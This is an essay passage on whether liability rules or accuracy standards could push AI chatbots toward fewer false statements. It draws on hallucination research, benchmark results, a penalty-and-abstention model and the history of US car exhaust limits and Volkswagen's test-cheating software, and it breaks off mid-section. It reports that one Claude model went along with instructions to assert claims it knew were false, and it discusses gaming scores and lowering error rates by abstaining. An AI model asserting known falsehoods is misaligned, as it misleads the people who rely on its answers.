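# Whether Liability or Legal Standards Can Force AI Models to Become More Truthful

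## What it means to force truthfulness by law

Generative AI systems are computer programs that write text or make images on request. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI Overviews above Google's search results. These systems sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact, as fluently as they state true ones. Researchers call such statements hallucinations.

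Governments have two main tools for pushing a provider (the company that develops an AI system or offers it to the public under its own name) toward fewer hallucinations. Courts can make the provider pay for the harm that false statements cause. Legislators and regulators can require a system to reach a set level of accuracy before anyone may offer it. Both tools are much older than AI, and lawmakers have sometimes used them to demand performance that no existing product could deliver. Whether they would work on language models depends partly on the law and partly on the fact that a provider can reduce the number of false statements by having its model answer less often, without teaching it anything.

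### Liability and standards

Liability is a legal duty, which a court imposes after a complaint, to pay for harm or stop causing it. Under negligence, the defendant pays only if it took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused however much care it took. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant went to prison for fraud. In a negligence case, the two sides would argue about how the provider had tested the model and handled earlier complaints. Under strict liability, those precautions would not excuse the provider, though they might reduce how often it is sued.

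A standard applies before anyone is harmed. A performance standard sets the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the method. It is a technology-forcing standard if existing technology cannot meet it when it is adopted, as with the exhaust limits that the US Congress set for cars in 1970. The lawmaker is betting that firms will develop the technology they need. For generative AI, the obvious candidate is an accuracy threshold, a numerical level of correctness that a system must reach to be lawful.

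In the classic paper *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell compared liability and regulation as ways of controlling accident risks and named four factors for choosing between them.

One factor in choosing between liability and regulation is who knows more about the risk. Liability works better when firms understand a risk better than the authorities do, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents will look for precautions that no regulator would think to require. AI providers know more about their own models than any regulator does, but they know much less about how people use the answers. For example, a wrong date may be harmless in a quiz but lose someone a lawsuit.

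By contrast, regulation looks better when the firm causing the harm has few assets, because the threat of damages deters less once the harm exceeds what the firm owns. This hardly matters for Google, but it matters a good deal for a start-up that puts its own name on a medical chatbot.

The main weakness of liability for false statements is probably that the injured party may never sue. People who read a false answer often never learn that it was false. Those who do may have lost little, or may be unable to show that the answer caused the loss. Defamation is a partial exception because it has an identifiable victim with a strong motive to complain.

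The remaining factor, administrative cost, favours liability because courts act only when someone has suffered harm, whereas a regulator must examine every system, including the harmless ones.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell argued that societies had chosen between liability and regulation in broadly rational ways, though he did not think a society had to pick only one. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) assumed that regulators know too little about the risk and that firms discount liability because they may escape suit or be unable to pay. In that model, using both tools is generally better than relying on either alone.

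### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Truthfulness here means the degree to which a model avoids stating falsehoods, regardless of what it internally represents as true. A model is honest when what it states matches what it internally represents as true. It is calibrated when its stated or internal confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers a calibrated model holds with 70% confidence are correct.

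Accuracy, honesty and calibration can fail separately. A model can honestly repeat an outdated benefit rate and still be wrong. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, lists outdated information presented as current among the recurring faults. Honesty failed when Claude Mythos 5.1 went along with instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. Anthropic reported that the model did this more often than other recent Claude models when it judged the harm to be low. Calibration, or at least its expression, failed when Claude Opus 5 confidently gave answers it was in fact unsure about, which Anthropic found in "a surprising number of cases".

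People use "truthfulness" in different senses, which causes confusion. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the technical report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats honesty as a cluster of properties and uses "truthfulness" for asserting only what the model believes. That is closer to what most people would call sincerity. A law against false statements would mostly concern whether the statements are true, since the job applicant in the example above loses the job even if the model "believed" the accusation.

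A legal standard would also need to define "false" carefully. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one mathematical theory of hallucination defines a fact as whatever belongs to the body of documents from which the training text comes. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks. That statement might still be true, which would matter to a judge.

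### Why models guess

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model fits the statistical patterns of an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts it toward useful behaviour. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traced false statements to both stages. (Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.)

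Their argument about pretraining turns writing into a yes-or-no test. Take a collection of plausible statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half picked at random from all the possible errors. Now use the model to sort them. If it assigns a statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, call the statement valid; otherwise call it an error. Some errors will end up in the valid pile. Each of these makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, yet the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much. Misclassified errors therefore come back at least doubled in what the model writes. With the valid statements taken into account as well, the result is

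error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration, which ordinary pretraining keeps small. For a person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so V/E is close to zero and the first term dominates.

That term is large wherever facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from general principles; they need to have seen it, preferably more than once. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of such facts appearing exactly once in the training text is approximately the model's minimum error rate on them after pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

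Even so, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered questions from a database, did arithmetic with a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be nearly useless as a chatbot. Their bound applies to models that have only been pretrained, and a developer could in principle use post-training to teach a model to withhold answers it is unsure of.

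Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have not done so because of how models are tested. Most benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They also asked one leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Web search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the same scoring still rewards a guess when the search is inconclusive.

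The bound for pretraining is a theorem, so it deserves more confidence than the claim that scoring makes hallucination persist. That claim is a hypothesis about how companies respond to leaderboards, and it is supported by a survey of benchmarks but not by any experiment testing whether a change in scoring changes a model. The hypothesis is still plausible, and it matters for law because a legal penalty is also a scoring rule.

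### How often current models are wrong

Whether the law can force AI models to become more truthful has no single answer, because a model can abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying it does not know. The error rate among answers is the share of a model's answers that are false, excluding abstentions. A model that abstains often can have a low error rate among answers and still be of little help.

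*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark launched by the testing company Artificial Analysis in October 2026, measures factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of all questions correctly.

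The models with high scores did well in two different ways. Fable 5.1's figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% unanswered or only partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and left more than a third unanswered or partly answered. Fable gave more correct answers than Carbon, but setting partial answers aside, roughly one in four of its answers was false, against one in fourteen of Carbon's. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, left even more questions unanswered. When it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one only 4% of the time, but its place outside the top three net scores implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

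That 4% is what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers a model gives as a share of all the questions it did not answer correctly. Fable 5.1's rate works out at about 70%, which does not mean that 70% of its answers are false. In mid-November, two newer models had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

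Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. When it first appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored slightly above zero, so they were right barely more often than wrong. The 2026 version dropped the questions that had become too easy, so the climb to 54 understates the gain. Any later estimate of how much a law made models more truthful will have to subtract this trend.

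A second benchmark, from the company Vectara, measures how often a model adds unsupported statements when it summarises a document. The website CodingFleet, a weak source, listed rates of 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 in mid-2026. Their makers have since replaced both models. Opus 4.7 did worse than GPT-5.5 at summaries but had the second-best net score on the Artificial Analysis test at the time, so a regulator who chose one benchmark over another would favour some models over others.

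Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, reports that across 4,326 searches the Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model, Gemini 3. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time without search.

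An AI answer can be correct without being fully supported by the sources it cites. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that, of 1,609 Overviews whose cited passages Oumi could recover, only 39% were both correct and fully supported by those passages. On 158 questions that both the older and newer models answered, the share of wrong answers fell from 11% to 6% with the newer model, but the share of correct and fully supported answers also fell, from 52% to 38%.

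Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people really search for. The objection has some force, because the questions in SimpleQA are ones that at least one AI model had already failed, which pushes error rates up, according to the technology news site The Decoder. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) instead used popular real searches and split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them, and for 4.1% the pages contradicted or conflicted with the claim. Webb's figure for unsupported claims was about a third, roughly three times as high, although both teams were careful and measured the same product within a few months of each other. Part of the gap comes from the questions, and part probably comes from the evidence, because Oumi checked claims against the cited passages while Xu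 and colleagues collected whole pages.

Almost none of the wrong answers in Google's AI Overviews will ever come before a judge. The Miami Herald article estimates their number by multiplying Oumi's error rate by Google's five trillion searches a year, which gives tens of millions an hour. That assumes an Overview on every search. In the sample that Xu and colleagues collected, one appeared on 13.7% of searches, which would lower the estimate to about seven million an hour. The number would be lower still if ordinary questions are easier than SimpleQA's.

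### What a penalty does to a model's answers

Suppose a provider gains a benefit b from each right answer and bears a cost L for each false one, while abstaining brings neither. If the model's confidence in an answer is p, and the model is calibrated, the expected value of answering is

pb − (1 − p)L

Answering has a positive expected payoff only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than L/(L + b), where L is the penalty for a falsehood and b is the benefit of a right answer. With no penalty, this threshold is zero and the model should always answer. The threshold is 50% if the penalty equals the benefit, and 90% if the penalty is nine times the benefit. Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule for benchmarks. They would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake.

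In an example with 100 questions, the model has 95% confidence in its answer to 60, 70% in its answer to another 25, and 30% in its answer to the last 15. The table gives the expected results at four penalty levels.

| Cost of a false answer | Confidence needed | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 79 | 21 | 21% |
| b | 50% | 85 | 74.5 | 10.5 | 12% |
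| 9b | 90% | 60 | 57 | 3 | 5% |
| 20b | 95.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

A penalty of 9b raises accuracy among the answers given from 79% to 95% without the model learning anything. The model withholds 40 answers it would otherwise have given, of which 22 are right and 18 are wrong. That trade is surely worth making for drug doses, but probably not for film trivia. At 20b the model stops answering altogether, because even its best answers are too likely to be wrong.

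Real models show the same trade-off. Republic World (2025) reports that on SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 75% of the questions incorrectly, while the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors and got 22% right. Since o4-mini got at most 25% right, the newer model was at most three percentage points less accurate. Anthropic found the opposite change in Mythos 5.1, which abstained less than its predecessor on factual questions and so gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, for a slightly lower net score.

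For a company facing lawsuits, L is the damages multiplied by the chance of having to pay them. If one harmful falsehood in a thousand leads to a payout, damages must reach 9,000b before the provider behaves as in the third row. This is a version of Shavell's point about escaping suit. Under negligence, L drops to zero once the provider has taken the required care. The rule's effect then depends heavily on whether a court counts abstention as part of that care.

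Penalties can still encourage real improvement. Suppose research would raise confidence on the 25 middling questions from 70% to 95%. With no penalty, the research is worth 6.25b to the provider, the value of the extra right answers. At a penalty of 9b it is worth 12.5b, because the provider can profitably answer 25 questions it would otherwise leave unanswered. The incentive peaks at a penalty of about 2.3b, where the research is worth nearly 21b, and then declines. It reaches zero at 19b, where an answer with 95% confidence is no longer profitable. A moderate penalty can therefore make research more attractive, but a very heavy one can remove the incentive for anything short of near-perfection. Abstention is quick and cheap, though, so a provider will usually try it first.

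The calculation assumes that the model is well calibrated. If it wrongly assigned 95% confidence to its answers on the 25 middling questions, a penalty of 9b would not stop it from answering them. It would answer 85 questions and get 10.5 wrong, an error rate among answers of 12% instead of the 5% implied by its confidence. Opus 5's overconfident answers suggest that this problem occurs in practice, and Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after post-training.

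An accuracy threshold raises the same issue. If the law required 90% of the answers given to be right, the model in the example would fail when it answered every question and pass when it answered only 60. If the law instead required correct answers to 75% of all questions, the cautious version would fail with 57 correct and the guessing version would pass with 79. The first rule would not force any new technology, since a database that mostly returned "I don't know" could satisfy it. A technology-forcing threshold would have to both limit false answers and require a minimum of useful ones.

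### Improvement, abstention, gaming and withdrawal

Firms have responded to this kind of legal pressure in four ways, including improvement and abstention. Lawmakers hope for improvement, which for a language model means more right answers as well as fewer false ones. Abstention also reduces falsehoods, but it has the drawback described above.

Gaming a measure means improving the score without improving what the score is meant to capture. AI companies have reasons to do this even when no law is involved. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement said that scores were "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the model's settings. Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said that the technical report did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its evaluations. The tests at issue included an internal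 hallucination benchmark. Reporting the best score is common in the industry and may be harmless in marketing, but companies would be more tempted to game the score if a licence to operate depended on it.

Withdrawal means removing a product, a feature or a kind of answer instead of improving it. It is broader than abstention, in which a model declines individual questions. Google already does something close to withdrawal by choice. It says it holds back AI Overviews on sensitive or rapidly changing topics, and Xu and colleagues found that the Overviews appeared markedly less often on politically sensitive searches. Google does not publish its criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this restraint comes from concern for accuracy and how much from fear of trouble.

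## Car exhaust limits in the United States after 1970

The US exhaust limits of 1970 are the best-known success of technology-forcing law. They covered carbon monoxide, which is poisonous; hydrocarbons, which are mostly unburned fuel; and nitrogen oxides, which form at high temperatures inside the engine. In 1952 the chemist A. J. Haagen-Smit had discovered that hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides from cars contribute to smog. New American cars now emit over 99% less of each pollutant per mile than cars did before regulation, according to *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2023). But the limits took effect years late, one was weaker than Congress had intended, and most carmakers met them with a device that already existed as a prototype.

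### Why Congress stopped waiting

Before 1970, regulators mostly asked for what carmakers could already do. In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles county supervisor, wanted to require control devices on cars sold in the county. The county's legal counsel advised that such a rule would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until a satisfactory device was on the market, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). California then tried basing its rules on existing technology instead of forcing new technology. Independent firms developed four devices, but carmakers used none of them, and many of the firms left the field, according to an article from the Air & Waste Management Association (2009).

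If a rule takes effect only once the technology to meet it exists, carmakers have a reason not to develop that technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls. The settlement barred them from filing joint statements with the agencies that set emission standards, according to a timeline on MIT OpenCourseWare.

Congress set much stricter limits in the Clean Air Act amendments of 31 December 1970. Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from 1975 models had to be at least 90% below the levels allowed for 1970 models, and nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90% from their 1971 level by 1976. The limits were 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. This was a performance standard, and in 1970 it was not clear how carmakers would meet it. Edmund Muskie, the chief Senate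 sponsor, accepted that industries might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

Carmakers thought the limits were impossible to meet. According to the website Resilience, Ford told Congress in 1970 that with existing technology it could not keep producing cars after 1 January 1975. Chrysler's director of emission control, Charles Heinen, had argued a year earlier that the industry had already done what was needed. He doubted that exhaust did much harm to health, put the national cost of developing further controls at $10 billion, and warned that these would worsen fuel economy (Johnson, 2016, *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*).

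### The court case and the delays

The 1970 law allowed the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a carmaker had tried in good faith to meet them and shown that the technology was unavailable, if a study by the National Academy of Sciences did not indicate otherwise, and if the public interest required the delay. Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed.

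William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's administrator, had data from 500 test cars, 116 of them run by makers of catalysts and other control devices, whom he had subpoenaed. These companies stood to gain if the limits stayed, so their evidence partly made up for the carmakers' better knowledge of their own engines. The evidence was still thin. Judge Leventhal (1973) recorded in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* that only one car had met the limits for both hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and that none had covered 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to comply. The National Academy had concluded that the technology was not yet available, though it thought the larger manufacturers might meet the limits under conditions such as low-lead fuel and replacement of the catalyst.

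Ruckelshaus refused the suspension anyway, based on a forecast. He multiplied emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor to estimate emissions at 50,000 miles. He then adjusted for factors including lead in the fuel, production cars performing worse than prototypes, and one replacement of the catalyst. He concluded from these figures that the carmakers had not shown that the technology was unavailable.

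The carmakers appealed, arguing that "available" meant already in existence when they applied. The court rejected this and held that the EPA could predict what engineers would achieve before production began, provided that it reasoned from evidence and not from a "crystal ball". But in February 1973 the court sent the case back to Ruckelshaus. According to his new decision, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), the court thought that wrongly refusing a delay could do more damage than wrongly granting one, because of the possible effect on jobs and the economy. It therefore wanted a high degree of confidence that carmakers could meet the limits, and it wanted the EPA to show in detail that its method of prediction was reliable. For generative AI, the equivalent would be an agency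 that forecast the accuracy of future models from tests of current ones and had to defend the forecast before a judge.

In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the year's delay but set interim limits. Cars sold in California, about a tenth of the national market, would have to meet limits strict enough to require catalysts: 0.9 grams per mile of hydrocarbons, 9.0 of carbon monoxide and 2.0 of nitrogen oxides. The rest of the country got looser limits, which he believed most models could meet without a catalyst. He worried that fitting a new device to every car at once would cause shortages of parts, badly machined components and assembly defects. California already had its own rules and the means to enforce them, and Ford and General Motors had proposed starting there.

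He underestimated how fast catalysts would spread. The National Research Council reports that 81% of new cars nationwide had one in the 1975 model year. This was probably partly because carmakers had been meeting earlier limits by adjusting combustion, which made cars less pleasant to drive and used more fuel. A catalyst cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine, so carmakers could avoid some of those compromises.

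Congress postponed the full limits again in 1977 and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit. The table shows the federal limits for cars in grams per mile, from Jacobsen and colleagues.

| Model years | Carbon monoxide | Hydrocarbons | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1968 (typical emissions, no limit) | 90 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| 1968–71 | 34 | 4.1 | no limit |
| 1972–74 | 28 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 1975–76 | 15 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
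| 1977–79 | 15 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 7.0 | 0.41 | 2.0 |
| 1981–93 | 3.4 | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| 1994–2000 | 3.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

The original hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six years late. The nitrogen oxide limit that Congress had wanted for 1976 did not begin to apply until the 1994 model year. Ford may have been right that the industry could not meet the 1970 timetable, which no one enforced, but the company was wrong about what would be possible a few years later.

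### What already existed

The catalytic converter was invented before Congress set these exhaust limits. Eugene Houdry, a French-born engineer, built one in the 1950s, and the Department of Transportation traced the later three-way version to research by carmakers and chemical firms in the same decade. A converter passes exhaust over metals such as platinum and palladium. The pollutants react on the surface to form mostly harmless gases, without consuming the metal.

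Houdry's device was far from ready for general use. It did not work with leaded petrol, and nobody had tested it in severe heat or cold, according to an account on the website e-mc2.gr. Lead, which oil companies added to petrol to stop engines knocking, coats the catalyst and disables it. Carmakers could not solve that problem alone, because drivers would need unleaded petrol wherever they went. The EPA therefore regulated the petrol industry too, ordering filling stations to stock unleaded fuel. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the rules requiring unleaded petrol in new cars with converters to 1974.

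Catalysts also still had to be made durable and suitable for mass production. Suppliers such as Corning and Engelhard worked on both problems with the carmakers. Ford used a catalyst in a single block, and General Motors used pellets. Honda and Chrysler tried to meet the 1975 interim limits by redesigning the engine instead.

The two-way catalyst of 1975 added oxygen to carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons but left nitrogen oxides largely unchanged. Removing nitrogen oxides requires taking oxygen away from them, so a three-way catalyst, which treats all three pollutants, must add and remove oxygen at the same time. It can do this only if the engine burns very close to 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel by weight. Carmakers therefore needed an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a small computer to correct the mixture continuously. Japanese manufacturers developed a three-way system in 1977, according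 to *The Timing of Technological Innovation* (Zhu, Takeishi and Yonekura, 2006). In the United States, the share of new cars with three-way catalysts, fuel injection or both rose from under 5% in 1980 to 69% in 1981, when the limit for nitrogen oxides was halved.

The law therefore forced the step from a working principle to a cheap, durable product and the fuel it needed. That fits the National Research Council's definition of technology forcing, which covers technology that has been shown to work experimentally but has not yet been developed for wide commercial use. Lawmakers would find it much harder to point to a comparable prototype of a chatbot that answers almost everything and is almost never wrong.

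### Patents

If the limits pushed firms to innovate, patents should show it. In *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) collected 2,098 successful US patent applications for automotive emission controls from 1970 to 1998. They searched by keyword and patent class, then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s. They rose again around the time of the next major amendments, in 1990.

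They then tested whether patenting rose with the strictness of the rules, measured by the estimated per-car cost of control equipment in earlier years. The link was positive and statistically significant for 1970–73 and 1990–93, the periods around the two big changes in the law. It was weakly negative for 1978–81, after Congress granted its second delay. The pattern held for both carmakers and their suppliers, and overall patenting in automotive technology did not explain it.

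This is decent evidence that firms responded to the law, but it is weaker than it looks. The patent data begin in 1970, so they do not show how much firms were inventing before Congress acted. The study also estimates a separate effect for each of seven periods from only 29 years of data. Lee and colleagues assumed that equipment costs stayed the same from 1970 to 1972, which leaves very little variation for estimating the effect in the crucial first period. They also acknowledge not knowing whether firms took the money from other research.

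### Emissions

Jacobsen and colleagues had much better emissions data, combining test results for new vehicles going back to the 1957 model year with 65 million records from used ones. Average carbon monoxide emissions from new vehicles fell from 83 grams per mile in the 1960s to 0.5 in 2020. Used cars improved by similar proportions over the years covered by their records, so carmakers did not merely get better at passing the official test.

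To separate the effect of the limits from other changes, researchers used the fact that different vehicles faced new limits at different times. California began regulating carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons with 1966 models, and the federal government with 1968 models. In each case, emissions of those two pollutants dropped when the limits began. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which nobody yet regulated, rose slightly, probably because carmakers had adjusted combustion in ways that produce more of them. For the 1990s, the researchers compared cars with light trucks, whose limits tightened by different amounts.

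The main estimates imply that making a limit 10% stricter cut emissions by roughly 5% to 10%. On that basis, Jacobsen and colleagues attribute between half and all of the long-term decline to the limits. The early estimates are weaker than the summary suggests. The combined figure for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in 1957–71 was 8%, but the figure for hydrocarbons alone was about 2% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. None of the regressions covers the model years from 1972 to 1981, when both kinds of catalyst were introduced. For those years the evidence comes from graphs, in which emissions fall when the limits tighten and level off when the limits stay the same.

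Those graphs are still fairly convincing, because it is hard to think of another reason for the decline. Pollution controls do not benefit the driver, and Jacobsen and colleagues found no evidence that buyers valued low emissions or even knew what their car emitted. People who use a chatbot, by contrast, want correct answers, so an accuracy law would probably add less than the exhaust limits did.

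### Why carmakers complied

The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave studied the exhaust limits in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005) and compared them with the air-bag mandate of 1969 in *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007). The same carmakers opposed both, but the results were very different. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) report in *Innovation and Technology Policy* that Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to the EPA's threat being more credible. The road-safety agency could postpone its own air-bag rule, so carmakers had reason to lobby it. The EPA could grant only a short delay, and a longer one required an act of Congress.

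Congress did grant longer delays, so the threat was only partly credible. Lee and his co-authors also object that the argument does not account for possible differences in how hard air bags and catalysts were to develop. Both points are fair, but carmakers in the early 1970s could not safely assume that Congress would grant those delays, and a firm without a catalyst would have been in serious trouble if a rival had one ready.

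Enforcement also depended on measuring emissions. The federal test runs a car on a kind of treadmill for about 30 minutes, with a specified fuel and a set speed for every second. The EPA has to certify each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, and later tests of cars in use can lead to recalls. Between 1975 and 2008, recalls affected 80 million vehicles, about 16% of those sold, though some involved only minor matters. Carmakers responded by leaving a margin, and new vehicles typically emitted about half the allowed amount. A fixed test is also easier to cheat on, as Volkswagen later did.

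A language model can lower the error rate among its answers by saying "I don't know" more often, even if that makes it less useful. Carmakers had no such option, because the exhaust limits were set in grams per mile, so a car had to drive to meet them, and a car that did not run would not have sold.

### Costs, and the case for a tax

Lee and colleagues cite an EPA estimate that the equipment needed for a 90% cut in emissions added about $746 to the cost of a car. Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that the benefits of later limits, in force from 2004 to 2016, were 10 to 15 times the costs. The 1970 limits were probably also worth their cost at the time, because cleaner air prevents deaths, but the estimate for the later limits does not establish this.

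Most economists would rather tax pollution than limit it. If the tax on each gram equalled the harm it did, people would cut emissions in the cheapest way, whether by buying a cleaner car, scrapping an old one or driving less. Carmakers would also have a reason to cut emissions below what a limit would require. But such a tax requires measuring each car's emissions. Roadside sensors are too inaccurate for individual cars, and owners find ways around scheduled tests when money depends on the result. A petrol tax is easy to collect, but it tracks fuel use much better than it tracks smog. Jacobsen and colleagues believe that no government has taxed these emissions directly.

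Most of the pollution comes from vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old, which limits on new cars don't cover. Stricter limits can even increase pollution from old cars, because they raise the price of new ones and people keep their old cars longer. Jacobsen and colleagues calculate that annual registration fees based on a vehicle's age and type would bring gains worth around $300 billion, mainly by getting the dirtiest cars scrapped. Poorer households would pay more of these fees because they tend to drive older cars, but they also breathe more of the exhaust.

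## Diesel and fuel-economy tests that carmakers gamed

The American exhaust test follows a fixed speed schedule, so engineers know in advance how fast the car will be going at each moment. They can tune the engine to run more cleanly at the test's speeds than at others, or program the car to detect the test and run differently during it.

### Volkswagen's software

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take effect. They realised that they could not build one that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2017 press release *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. They decided to cheat with software that recognised the speed schedules regulators publish for the test. The car ran its emission controls fully during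 the test but cut them back on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

American law calls such software a defeat device, a term for anything that bypasses or disables a required part of a car's emission controls. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with the software in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

Around 2012, parts in some of the cars began to fail, and the engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which strained the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only when they detected a test. They also made the software check the steering angle, since nobody steers a car during a treadmill test. Volkswagen installed the change in cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

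The discovery was almost accidental. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could achieve low emissions of nitrogen oxides, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers it hired. It looked to the United States because the limits there were strict. The contract was worth about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

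For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on Californian motorways, city streets and mountain roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had emitted about half the limit or less in the California regulator's laboratory. Cold starts could not explain the difference, because the road tests began with warm engines, which usually pollute less. The report did not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that both cars were Volkswagens.

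Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory do not prove cheating. Carder said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a difference of three to four times over a whole trip would not surprise the team. The dirtier Volkswagen emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory, which is much harder to explain without cheating. Regulators still spent over a year asking Volkswagen for an explanation, while its staff blamed mechanical and technical faults.

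Volkswagen engineers admitted the truth to California's regulators on 3 September 2015. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September and announced a week later that it would start screening cars for defeat devices, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion over the cars and the pollution they caused. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion in civil settlements. It also had to road-test its cars with the kind of equipment that had exposed it.

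These sums come to about $20 billion, or $34,000 for each car. No carmaker would knowingly accept that cost, but if Volkswagen's managers had foreseen it and put the chance of discovery at 2%, the expected cost would have been under $700 a car. The official laboratory test gave them little reason to think the chance was higher.

The car from another maker mostly met the limit on the road, except on mountain routes, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Like one of the Volkswagens, it removed nitrogen oxides from the exhaust using a catalyst supplied with urea. Three cars are too few to say much about diesels in general, as Thompson and colleagues acknowledged, but the results suggest that compliance was possible and that Volkswagen cheated to avoid the cost or inconvenience.

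### Lawful tuning in Europe

European carmakers found ways to improve their cars' official fuel consumption figures without any hidden software. The European Union announced limits on carbon dioxide from new cars in 2007, adopted them in 2009 and began enforcing them in 2012. The limits applied to the average across each company's new cars. A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend directly on how much fuel it burns, so the rule in effect limited fuel consumption too. Several countries also began taxing cars according to the same official figures.

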